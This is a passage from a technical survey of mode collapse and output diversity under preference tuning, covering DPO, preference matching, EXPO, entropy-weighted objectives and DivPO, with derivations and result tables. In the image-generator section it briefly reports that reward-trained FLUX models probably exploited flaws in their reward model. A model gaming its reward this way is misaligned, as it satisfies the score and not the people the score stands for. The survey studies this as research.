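The source of the training responses also affects diversity. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, trained Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B with supervised fine-tuning and five preference methods, including DPO and PPO. Adapting the models to a new domain by training them on a larger model's responses raised quality but caused mode collapse. Llama's highest win rate on news summaries, 83%, came from supervised fine-tuning on the larger model's summaries, so a ranking by win rate would favour the kind of training data that caused the collapse.

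Supervised fine-tuning can also repair collapse. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* trained four models on samples from target distributions, and more samples brought the models' collision probabilities closer to those of the targets. This makes sense because supervised fine-tuning rewards a model for matching the frequencies in its data. Training on many varied examples therefore favours variety, while training on only a few, or on examples from one or two similar teachers, favours a narrow range of answers.

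### Surveys of many models

Broader tests find little variety in most current models but don't isolate the cause. *NoveltyBench* tested 20 leading models and found that they produced significantly less variety than human writers. Larger models were often less varied than smaller ones from the same family, but models in a family can also differ in their data and training, so this doesn't show that size causes collapse. Asking a model for another answer with its earlier answers still in the context increased variety, as Verbalized Sampling did.

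*Artificial Hivemind* reported that models from many developers gave similar answers when asked the same thing repeatedly, and that different models' answers also resembled each other. In its best-known example, answers to "Write a metaphor involving time" fell into two clusters. The similarity between developers' models is hard to attribute to any one loss function, since the models may have learned from similar text or from each other's output.

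Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, re-examined three of these results. They grouped the metaphors by what each compares time to, and found that the two-cluster description didn't hold. They also objected to using the similarity between answers to unrelated prompts as the baseline. Any two answers to one prompt share a topic and a task, so even answers from two people would look alike by that standard. With a more demanding baseline, much but not all of the reported sameness disappeared. They also found that changes to the prompt reliably increased variety. They leave open whether the "hivemind" is real.

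Their objection also applies to the 0.7 similarity that Fortier and colleagues report, since no one knows how similar human answers to the same requests would be. The objection matters less when comparing training stages, because the prompts stay the same.

### Image generators

Reward-based training has a similar effect on models that generate images. In *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained the image model FLUX to earn high scores from HPS-v2.1, a model of human taste. One method, Flow-GRPO, raised that score from 0.310 to 0.367, while a measure of the range of artistic styles fell from 0.179 to 0.044. Another, DanceGRPO, raised the score to 0.361 and lowered the range of styles to 0.130. The variety of faces, layouts and lighting also fell under both methods. A separate measure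 of aesthetic quality fell too, so the models were probably exploiting flaws in the reward as well as satisfying people's tastes. A third method, SRPO, didn't raise the score, and the range of styles increased to 0.234. The diversity measures use prompts that ask for different faces or styles, so they test whether a model can still follow varied instructions, not how much its images vary when the same prompt is repeated.

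## Methods that aim for a spread of good responses

Several methods try to stop preference training from concentrating a model's output, but their designers disagree about how often a model should give each response. A common target is the preference-proportional policy, which gives each response in proportion to how often people prefer it. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, defend it with the example of a restaurant chain choosing whether to add a vegan dish or a spicy meat dish to its menu. The best choice may depend on whether customers split 90 to 10 or 20 to 80, and the chain can't learn the split from a model that always names the more popular dish.

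### The dispute over the target

Matching the proportions of people's preferences works badly when only one answer is right or safe. If 5% of raters preferred a harmful answer to a refusal, a model that matched them would give the harmful answer to one request in twenty when choosing between the two. Xiao and colleagues therefore want matching only for prompts that depend on opinion or taste. Their training objective doesn't make this distinction, so engineers would have to sort the prompts themselves.

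The right target also depends on why people disagree. Xiao and colleagues cite disagreement rates of 37% and 23% in ratings by trained labellers as evidence that preferences differ. Slocum and colleagues cite a rate of 37% for Anthropic's dialogues, but say that much of it is probably random noise. If everyone preferred the same response and one label in five were a mistake, the preference-proportional policy would give the worse response 20% of the time. DPO at $\beta=0.5$ with a uniform reference policy would square the odds and reduce this to 6%. Exaggerating the majority's preference can therefore correct mistakes, much as a majority vote does. With only one anonymous label per pair, nobody can tell a mistake from a real difference in taste.

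MARA targets equal probability for all responses above a quality threshold, while inverse probability scaling targets probabilities proportional to reward.

### Preferences as a probability distribution

Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues (2023), in *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences*, set out the assumption behind the preference-proportional target. They suppose that each rater has an implicit distribution $q$ over responses and prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ with probability

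$$\frac{q(y_1)}{q(y_1)+q(y_2)}$$

Under the Luce choice rule, a rater chooses between two responses in proportion to their probabilities under a distribution $q$. This rule has the same form as the Bradley–Terry model. If a reward model is fitted to the true preference rates, and every pair of responses can appear in the data, then $e^{r(y)}$ is provably proportional to $q(y)$. Fitting the reward model therefore estimates a probability distribution, which engineers could in principle use as the policy without maximising any reward. In a simulation, a small network trained on 32,768 comparisons recovered a rater's distribution with two separate peaks.

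Under this assumption, DPO converges to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,q^{1/\beta}$, the exaggerated optimum derived earlier. But Dumoulin and colleagues point out that DPO would recover $q$ exactly if raters behaved differently. They would have to judge each response by how much more likely it is under $q$ than under the reference policy, and choose $y_1$ over $y_2$ with odds of

$$\left(\frac{q(y_1)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1)}{q(y_2)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2)}\right)^{\beta}$$

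People seem unlikely to choose this way, because engineers pick $\beta$. If two responses are equally common under the reference model, and a rater's ideal model would give one ten times as often as the other, then at $\beta=0.1$ the rater would prefer that response only 56% of the time.

Dumoulin and colleagues also question whether $q$ is a good policy even if raters follow the Luce rule. One difficulty is that long texts can vary in many more ways than short ones, so each long text tends to have a lower probability. They trained a model on sentences of 30 to 50 tokens and used it as a simulated rater. Under the Luce rule, this rater preferred sentences of at most 20 tokens to long ones 97% of the time, although its own distribution consisted almost entirely of long sentences. Dividing each log-probability by the sentence's length reduced the figure to 5%.

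The same problem affects a policy fitted to real ratings. Suppose people like all good answers equally, and a question has a thousand good short answers and a million good long ones. The preference-proportional policy would then give a long answer 99.9% of the time, although nobody prefers long answers.

Combining data from raters with opposite tastes causes another difficulty. In a simulation by Dumoulin and colleagues, one rater likes iced coffee and another likes hot coffee. A randomly chosen rater compares each pair of coffees, and the data don't record which one. A model fitted as though one person had made all the choices learns to serve lukewarm coffee, which neither rater enjoys.

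For example, suppose half of the raters rank iced coffee first and hot coffee last, the other half do the reverse, and everyone ranks lukewarm coffee second. Every comparison then splits evenly, so the preference-proportional policy serves each coffee a third of the time. Serving iced and hot coffee half of the time each would represent people's favourites better, but the combined preference rates don't show this.

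The same failure occurred with language models. A model trained on the combined choices of two simulated raters, one who liked short sentences and one who liked long ones, often wrote medium-length sentences. When a single simulated rater liked both lengths, the trained model wrote both. Dumoulin and colleagues found a way to separate the two raters' tastes in the coffee simulation without knowing who had made each choice, but the method failed in the sentence-length experiment.

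### Preference matching

Xiao and colleagues work out which regulariser makes the preference-proportional policy optimal when it is added to the reward. They consider objectives of the form

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(y)+R(\pi(y))\big]$$

At the optimum, moving a little probability from one response to another can't improve the objective, so $r(y)+R(\pi)+\pi R'(\pi)$ must be the same for every response. Under the preference-proportional policy, $r(y)$ equals $\log\pi(y)$ plus a constant. Substituting this gives

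$$\frac{d}{d\pi}\big[\pi R(\pi)\big]=-\log\pi+\text{constant}$$

and integrating gives

$$R(\pi)=-\log\pi+C_1+\frac{C_2}{\pi}$$

The last two terms don't affect the optimum, because the average of $C_1$ is always $C_1$ and the average of $C_2/\pi(y)$ is always $C_2$ times the number of responses. The average of the remaining term, $-\log\pi$, is the policy's entropy. Preference matching therefore maximises expected reward plus entropy, with a weight of one on the entropy.

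In the three-response example, the optimal probabilities are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. This objective is equivalent to RLHF with $\beta=1$ and a uniform reference policy, so it removes both the exponent $1/\beta$ that exaggerates preferences and the influence of the original reference policy.

Language models need some of that influence. The vocabulary of OPT-1.3B, one of the models that Xiao and colleagues trained, has 50,272 tokens, so there are about $10^{47}$ strings of ten tokens, nearly all of them nonsense. If all the nonsense had the same reward, a good answer would need a reward 108 higher to be as likely as all the nonsense together, and no realistic number of labels could establish such a gap.

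In practice, direct preference matching failed to produce natural text. Xiao and colleagues measured perplexity, which rises as text becomes less predictable and is usually low for fluent text. For OPT-1.3B, perplexity was about 2,344 with preference matching and 7 with ordinary RLHF. For Llama-2-7B, the two scores were much closer, at 7.15 and 5.48.

Conditional preference matching divides responses into meaningful and meaningless ones. Meaningful responses keep the regulariser $-\log\pi$, while meaningless ones get $-\log(\pi/\varepsilon)$, with $\varepsilon$ very small. At the optimum, a meaningless response is $\varepsilon$ times as likely as a meaningful one with the same reward, and the odds among meaningful responses still match people's preferences. The method needs a good rule for deciding which responses are meaningful. In ordinary RLHF, the reference policy makes nonsense unlikely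 instead.

Xiao and colleagues tested the conditional method by measuring the KL divergence between the trained policy and the distribution implied by the reward model. The divergence fell from 2.23 with ordinary RLHF to 1.57 with the conditional method for Llama-2-7B, and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B. An exact match would give zero, so a considerable mismatch remained. The divergence doesn't measure quality, so these figures don't establish that the answers were equally good.

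Preference matching also doesn't correct false certainty, because it matches the preferences predicted by the reward model rather than people's actual preferences. If having only one label per comparison leads the reward model to exaggerate the gap between two responses, the matched policy will exaggerate it too.

### The two EXPO losses

Hu and colleagues aim for the same target without a reward model and without sampling from the policy during training. They call their approach explicit preference optimisation (EXPO) and propose two losses. The compositional loss is

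$$\mathbb{E}_{(y_w,y_l)}\left[\log\left(1+\frac{\pi(y_l)}{\pi(y_w)}\right)\right]+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$$

The first term is the DPO loss with $\beta=1$ and a uniform reference policy. With true preference rates, it is lowest when the policy's odds equal people's odds. The penalty strength $\beta$ now only weights the forward KL divergence instead of acting as an exponent. Fisch and colleagues add the same divergence term to ordinary DPO.

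The regression loss uses the share of a pair's probability that a policy gives to one response. Let $s=\pi(y_w)/(\pi(y_w)+\pi(y_l))$ be the preferred response's share under the trained policy, and $s_{\text{ref}}$ its share under the reference policy. With $\beta$ between 0 and 1, the loss is

$$\mathbb{E}_{(y_w,y_l)}\Big[\big(s-\beta s_{\text{ref}}-(1-\beta)\big)^2\Big]$$

If a share $p$ of labels favours the first response, and $s$ and $s_{\text{ref}}$ now refer to that response, the loss on the pair is lowest at

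$$s=\beta s_{\text{ref}}+(1-\beta)\,p$$

This is a weighted average of the reference policy's share and people's preference rate. If the reference policy gives two responses equally often and people prefer one over the other by two to one, the preferred response gets 63% of the pair's probability at $\beta=0.2$.

Hu and colleagues proved that a broad family of losses can't tend to the preference-proportional policy as $\beta$ falls, but neither EXPO loss belongs to that family. Losses in the family compare the policy's odds with the reference policy's, whereas the EXPO losses compare them directly with people's. With the EXPO losses, the reference policy's influence fades as $\beta$ falls, and the policy's odds stay finite. If the reference policy already matches people's preferences, both EXPO losses leave it unchanged at any $\beta$, whereas DPO would sharpen it.

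With a single label per pair, people's apparent odds of preferring the chosen response are infinite, so the optimal policy under either EXPO loss still approaches a one-response policy as $\beta$ falls to zero. At the settings that Hu and colleagues used for Anthropic's dialogues, the policy is less concentrated. The table shows the exact optimum for a prompt with one label and only two possible responses, which are equally likely under the reference policy.

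| Loss | $\beta$ | Odds of the preferred response |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.1 | infinite |
| IPO | 0.1 | 148 to 1 |
| EXPO, compositional | 0.05 | 41 to 1 |
| EXPO, regression | 0.2 | 9 to 1 |

Since $\beta$ plays a different role in each loss, the table compares these particular settings rather than the losses in general.

The regression loss depends only on the relative probability of the two responses in each training pair, so it doesn't constrain the probability of responses outside those pairs. A policy that nearly always answers "Gregory" could still minimise it. The compositional loss does constrain other responses through its forward KL term, but this term only weakly penalises nonsense that the reference policy almost never produces.

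### Tests of EXPO

In the three-response simulation by Hu and colleagues, DPO, IPO and f-DPO all collapsed at $\beta=0.00001$, while the compositional EXPO loss produced a policy with probabilities close to 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. This confirms the theory, but the comparison favours EXPO. At such a small $\beta$, the EXPO loss is almost the same as DPO's loss at $\beta=1$ with a uniform reference policy, which has the same optimum. The comparisons also followed the true preference rates, so the simulation didn't test training with only one label per pair.

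Another simulation used two prompts. The reference policy was already ideal on the first but poor on the second, where it gave probabilities of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 instead of the ideal 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4. EXPO kept the ideal policy on the first prompt at every $\beta$ and improved the policy on the second over a broad range of $\beta$. The other methods moved further from the ideal policy on the first prompt as $\beta$ fell.

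Hu and colleagues then trained Pythia 2.8B, an open language model, on Anthropic's dialogues and on film reviews from IMDb. They used GPT-4 to compare the trained models' responses with the preferred responses in the data, and report that both forms of EXPO had significantly higher win rates than DPO and IPO. On the dialogues, EXPO also did better than SimPO and KTO, a method that learns from responses individually labelled good or bad.

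The advantage was less consistent for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model evaluated on AlpacaEval 2. The regression loss and DPO both had a win rate of 14.6%. With a correction for response length, the regression loss scored 20.3% and DPO 16.7%.

The variety measurements use 25 sampled responses to each test prompt from the dialogues. Higher numbers in the table mean more variety, except in the overlap column.

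| Method | Entropy per token | Overlap in wording | Distinct words | Distinct word pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.033 | 0.93 | 0.018 | 0.29 |
| EXPO, compositional | 0.036 | 0.90 | 0.025 | 0.35 |
| EXPO, regression | 0.035 | 0.88 | 0.023 | 0.33 |

EXPO did better on every measure, but responses to the same prompt still shared much of their wording. The differences between DPO and EXPO were also small compared with those in theory, where their optimal odds can differ by many orders of magnitude. Perhaps training stopped far from either optimum, or the model already gave similar responses before preference training.

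EXPO's higher win rates suggest that it didn't gain variety by lowering quality. However, Hu and colleagues didn't measure the quality of the more varied samples they used to test diversity. For that test, they drew each token from the most likely tokens that together had 95% of the probability. For win rates, they used 80%, which makes samples less varied.

### A separate weight for entropy

Slocum and colleagues give entropy its own weight, $\alpha$. This replaces the exponent $1/\beta$ on people's odds with $1/\alpha$ and raises the reference policy's probabilities to the power $\beta/\alpha$. Setting $\alpha=1$ removes the exaggeration of people's preferences. But if $\beta$ stays at 0.1, the exponent on the reference policy is also 0.1, so a response that the reference policy gives a million times less often than another would be only about four times less likely at equal reward. This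 could bring back the problem of preference matching, because many of the responses that the reference policy rarely gives are nonsense.

The best results came from values of $\alpha$ between DPO's 0.1 and the proportional value of 1. Slocum and colleagues suggest that quality fell at larger values because the labels are noisy, and some exaggeration would correct for this noise. The reference policy's weaker influence is another plausible cause. Raising $\beta$ in DPO to the same value as $\alpha$ would separate the two explanations, because it would reduce the exaggeration equally while keeping the reference policy's full influence.

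They instead compared their method with sampling from a DPO model at higher temperatures, a common way to get more varied text without retraining. They paired three measures of quality with three of diversity and plotted nine trade-off curves over a range of settings, so that diversity could be compared at similar quality. Their method beat ordinary temperature sampling on all nine curves, and on six it also beat three techniques that exclude unlikely tokens. When asked for a two-sentence story about a doctor, the DPO model kept using the same name. At a temperature of 1.4 it used more names but sometimes produced non-words. The new method, with $\alpha$ twice $\beta$, also varied the names but made far fewer such errors.

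Slocum and colleagues attribute this advantage to their optimum being the DPO optimum raised to the power $\beta/\alpha$ and rescaled. This acts like a temperature on whole responses, so their order from most to least likely doesn't change. Ordinary temperature acts on each token separately and can change that order.

Keeping the order doesn't guarantee fluent text, though, because a huge number of unlikely strings can still have a large total probability. If each token's probability didn't depend on the tokens before it, the two kinds of temperature would produce the same policy. The measured advantage may therefore come partly from training on fluent comparisons and stopping before the optimum.

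On the hard GSM8K problems, the method needed 84 attempts per problem to solve as many as DPO solved with 128. DPO did better on the easy and medium problems.

The separate weight addresses the exponent $1/\beta$ but not false certainty. With one label on a pair, the loss still has no finite minimum for any $\alpha$. The loss also depends only on the odds within each pair, so, like DPO's, it doesn't determine the pair's total probability.

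### Rare responses as the preferred ones

*Diverse Preference Optimization* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) keeps the DPO loss but changes how the training pairs are chosen. Engineers who generate their own pairs often sample several responses and pair the highest-scoring one with the lowest-scoring one. The paper's method, DivPO, instead uses a rare good response as the preferred one and a common poor response as the rejected one.

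For each prompt, the method samples a pool of responses and scores them with a reward model. Responses count as good if they score within $\rho$ of the highest score and poor if they score within $\rho$ of the lowest, where $\rho$ is a percentage of the range between the two. If scores run from 0 to 10 and $\rho$ is 30%, good responses score at least 7 and poor ones at most 3. The preferred response is the most unusual good one, and the rejected response is the least unusual poor one. At $\rho=0$, the method compares the best response with the worst. Lanchantin and colleagues tried three measures of how unusual a response is: its probability under the model, how often its words appear in the pool, and an assessment by another language model.

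In the first test of DivPO, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was prompted for a random person's first name, city of birth and occupation in a fixed format. Before training, more than 10% of the people it generated were called Astrid. Every correctly formatted output earned the same reward, so DivPO preferred rare outputs to common ones, with some extra pairs to teach the format. The table is based on 10,000 outputs per model and shows the version of DivPO that measures rarity by word frequency. Variety is the number of distinct names, cities or occupations divided by the number of valid outputs, averaged over the three attributes.

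| Method | Variety | Valid outputs | Score from a reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 24.1% | 45.5% | 0.141 |
| DPO, fixed responses | 20.4% | 99.3% | 0.142 |
| DivPO, fixed responses | 45.0% | 98.7% | 0.139 |
| Online DPO | 8.5% | 100.0% | 0.139 |
| Online DivPO | 54.1% | 99.8% | 0.141 |

Online DivPO produced more than six times as much variety as online DPO, and its responses scored slightly higher on the reward model. The paper's main reported gain, 45.6%, is the difference in variety between the two methods in percentage points.

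Comparison with the untrained model is harder because that model produced fewer than half as many valid outputs, and a smaller sample usually contains fewer repeats. The small fall under DPO with fixed responses may therefore not be a real loss of variety. Online DPO did reduce variety, since the model gave about 850 distinct values per attribute in 10,000 valid outputs after training, compared with about 1,100 in 4,600 before.

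DivPO mainly addresses an imbalance that the DPO optimum would preserve, where a model gives some equally good responses far more often than others. Because it keeps the DPO loss, it doesn't remove the exponent $1/\beta$ or the effect of unanimous labels. If training continued long enough on fixed pairs in which rare names always win, those names could become the most common. Online training can correct this, because a name that becomes common starts to lose comparisons. This may partly explain why the online version did better.

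In the second test, the model had to list five words that could appear in a story with a given title. Lanchantin and colleagues trained on 5,000 titles and sampled 16 responses for each test title. With $\rho=30\%$ and rarity measured by the model's own probabilities, DivPO produced 74.6% more distinct words than DPO, but its reward was 6.4% lower, so this comparison did not hold quality constant. They also varied the baseline model's temperature and DPO's $\beta$, and found that DivPO had more variety than these baselines at any given reward, which is stronger evidence than a comparison at a single setting.

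They then gave each set of five words to the original Llama model, which wrote a one-paragraph story from it. The table shows the number of distinct words across the 16 stories for each title.

| Source of the five words | Distinct words | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 766 | 0.1609 |
| DPO | 708 | 0.1638 |
| DivPO, $\rho=1\%$ | 709 | 0.1638 |
| DivPO, $\rho=10\%$ | 737 | 0.1625 |
| DivPO, $\rho=20\%$ | 784 | 0.1603 |
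| DivPO, $\rho=50\%$ | 921 | 0.1528 |

DivPO added almost no variety when its reward exactly matched DPO's. At $\rho=10\%$, its stories had 4% more distinct words than DPO's and slightly lower reward, and larger gains in variety came with larger losses of reward. The original model wrote all of the stories, so these figures measure how varied the five-word prompts made them, not how varied a DivPO-trained model's own stories would be.
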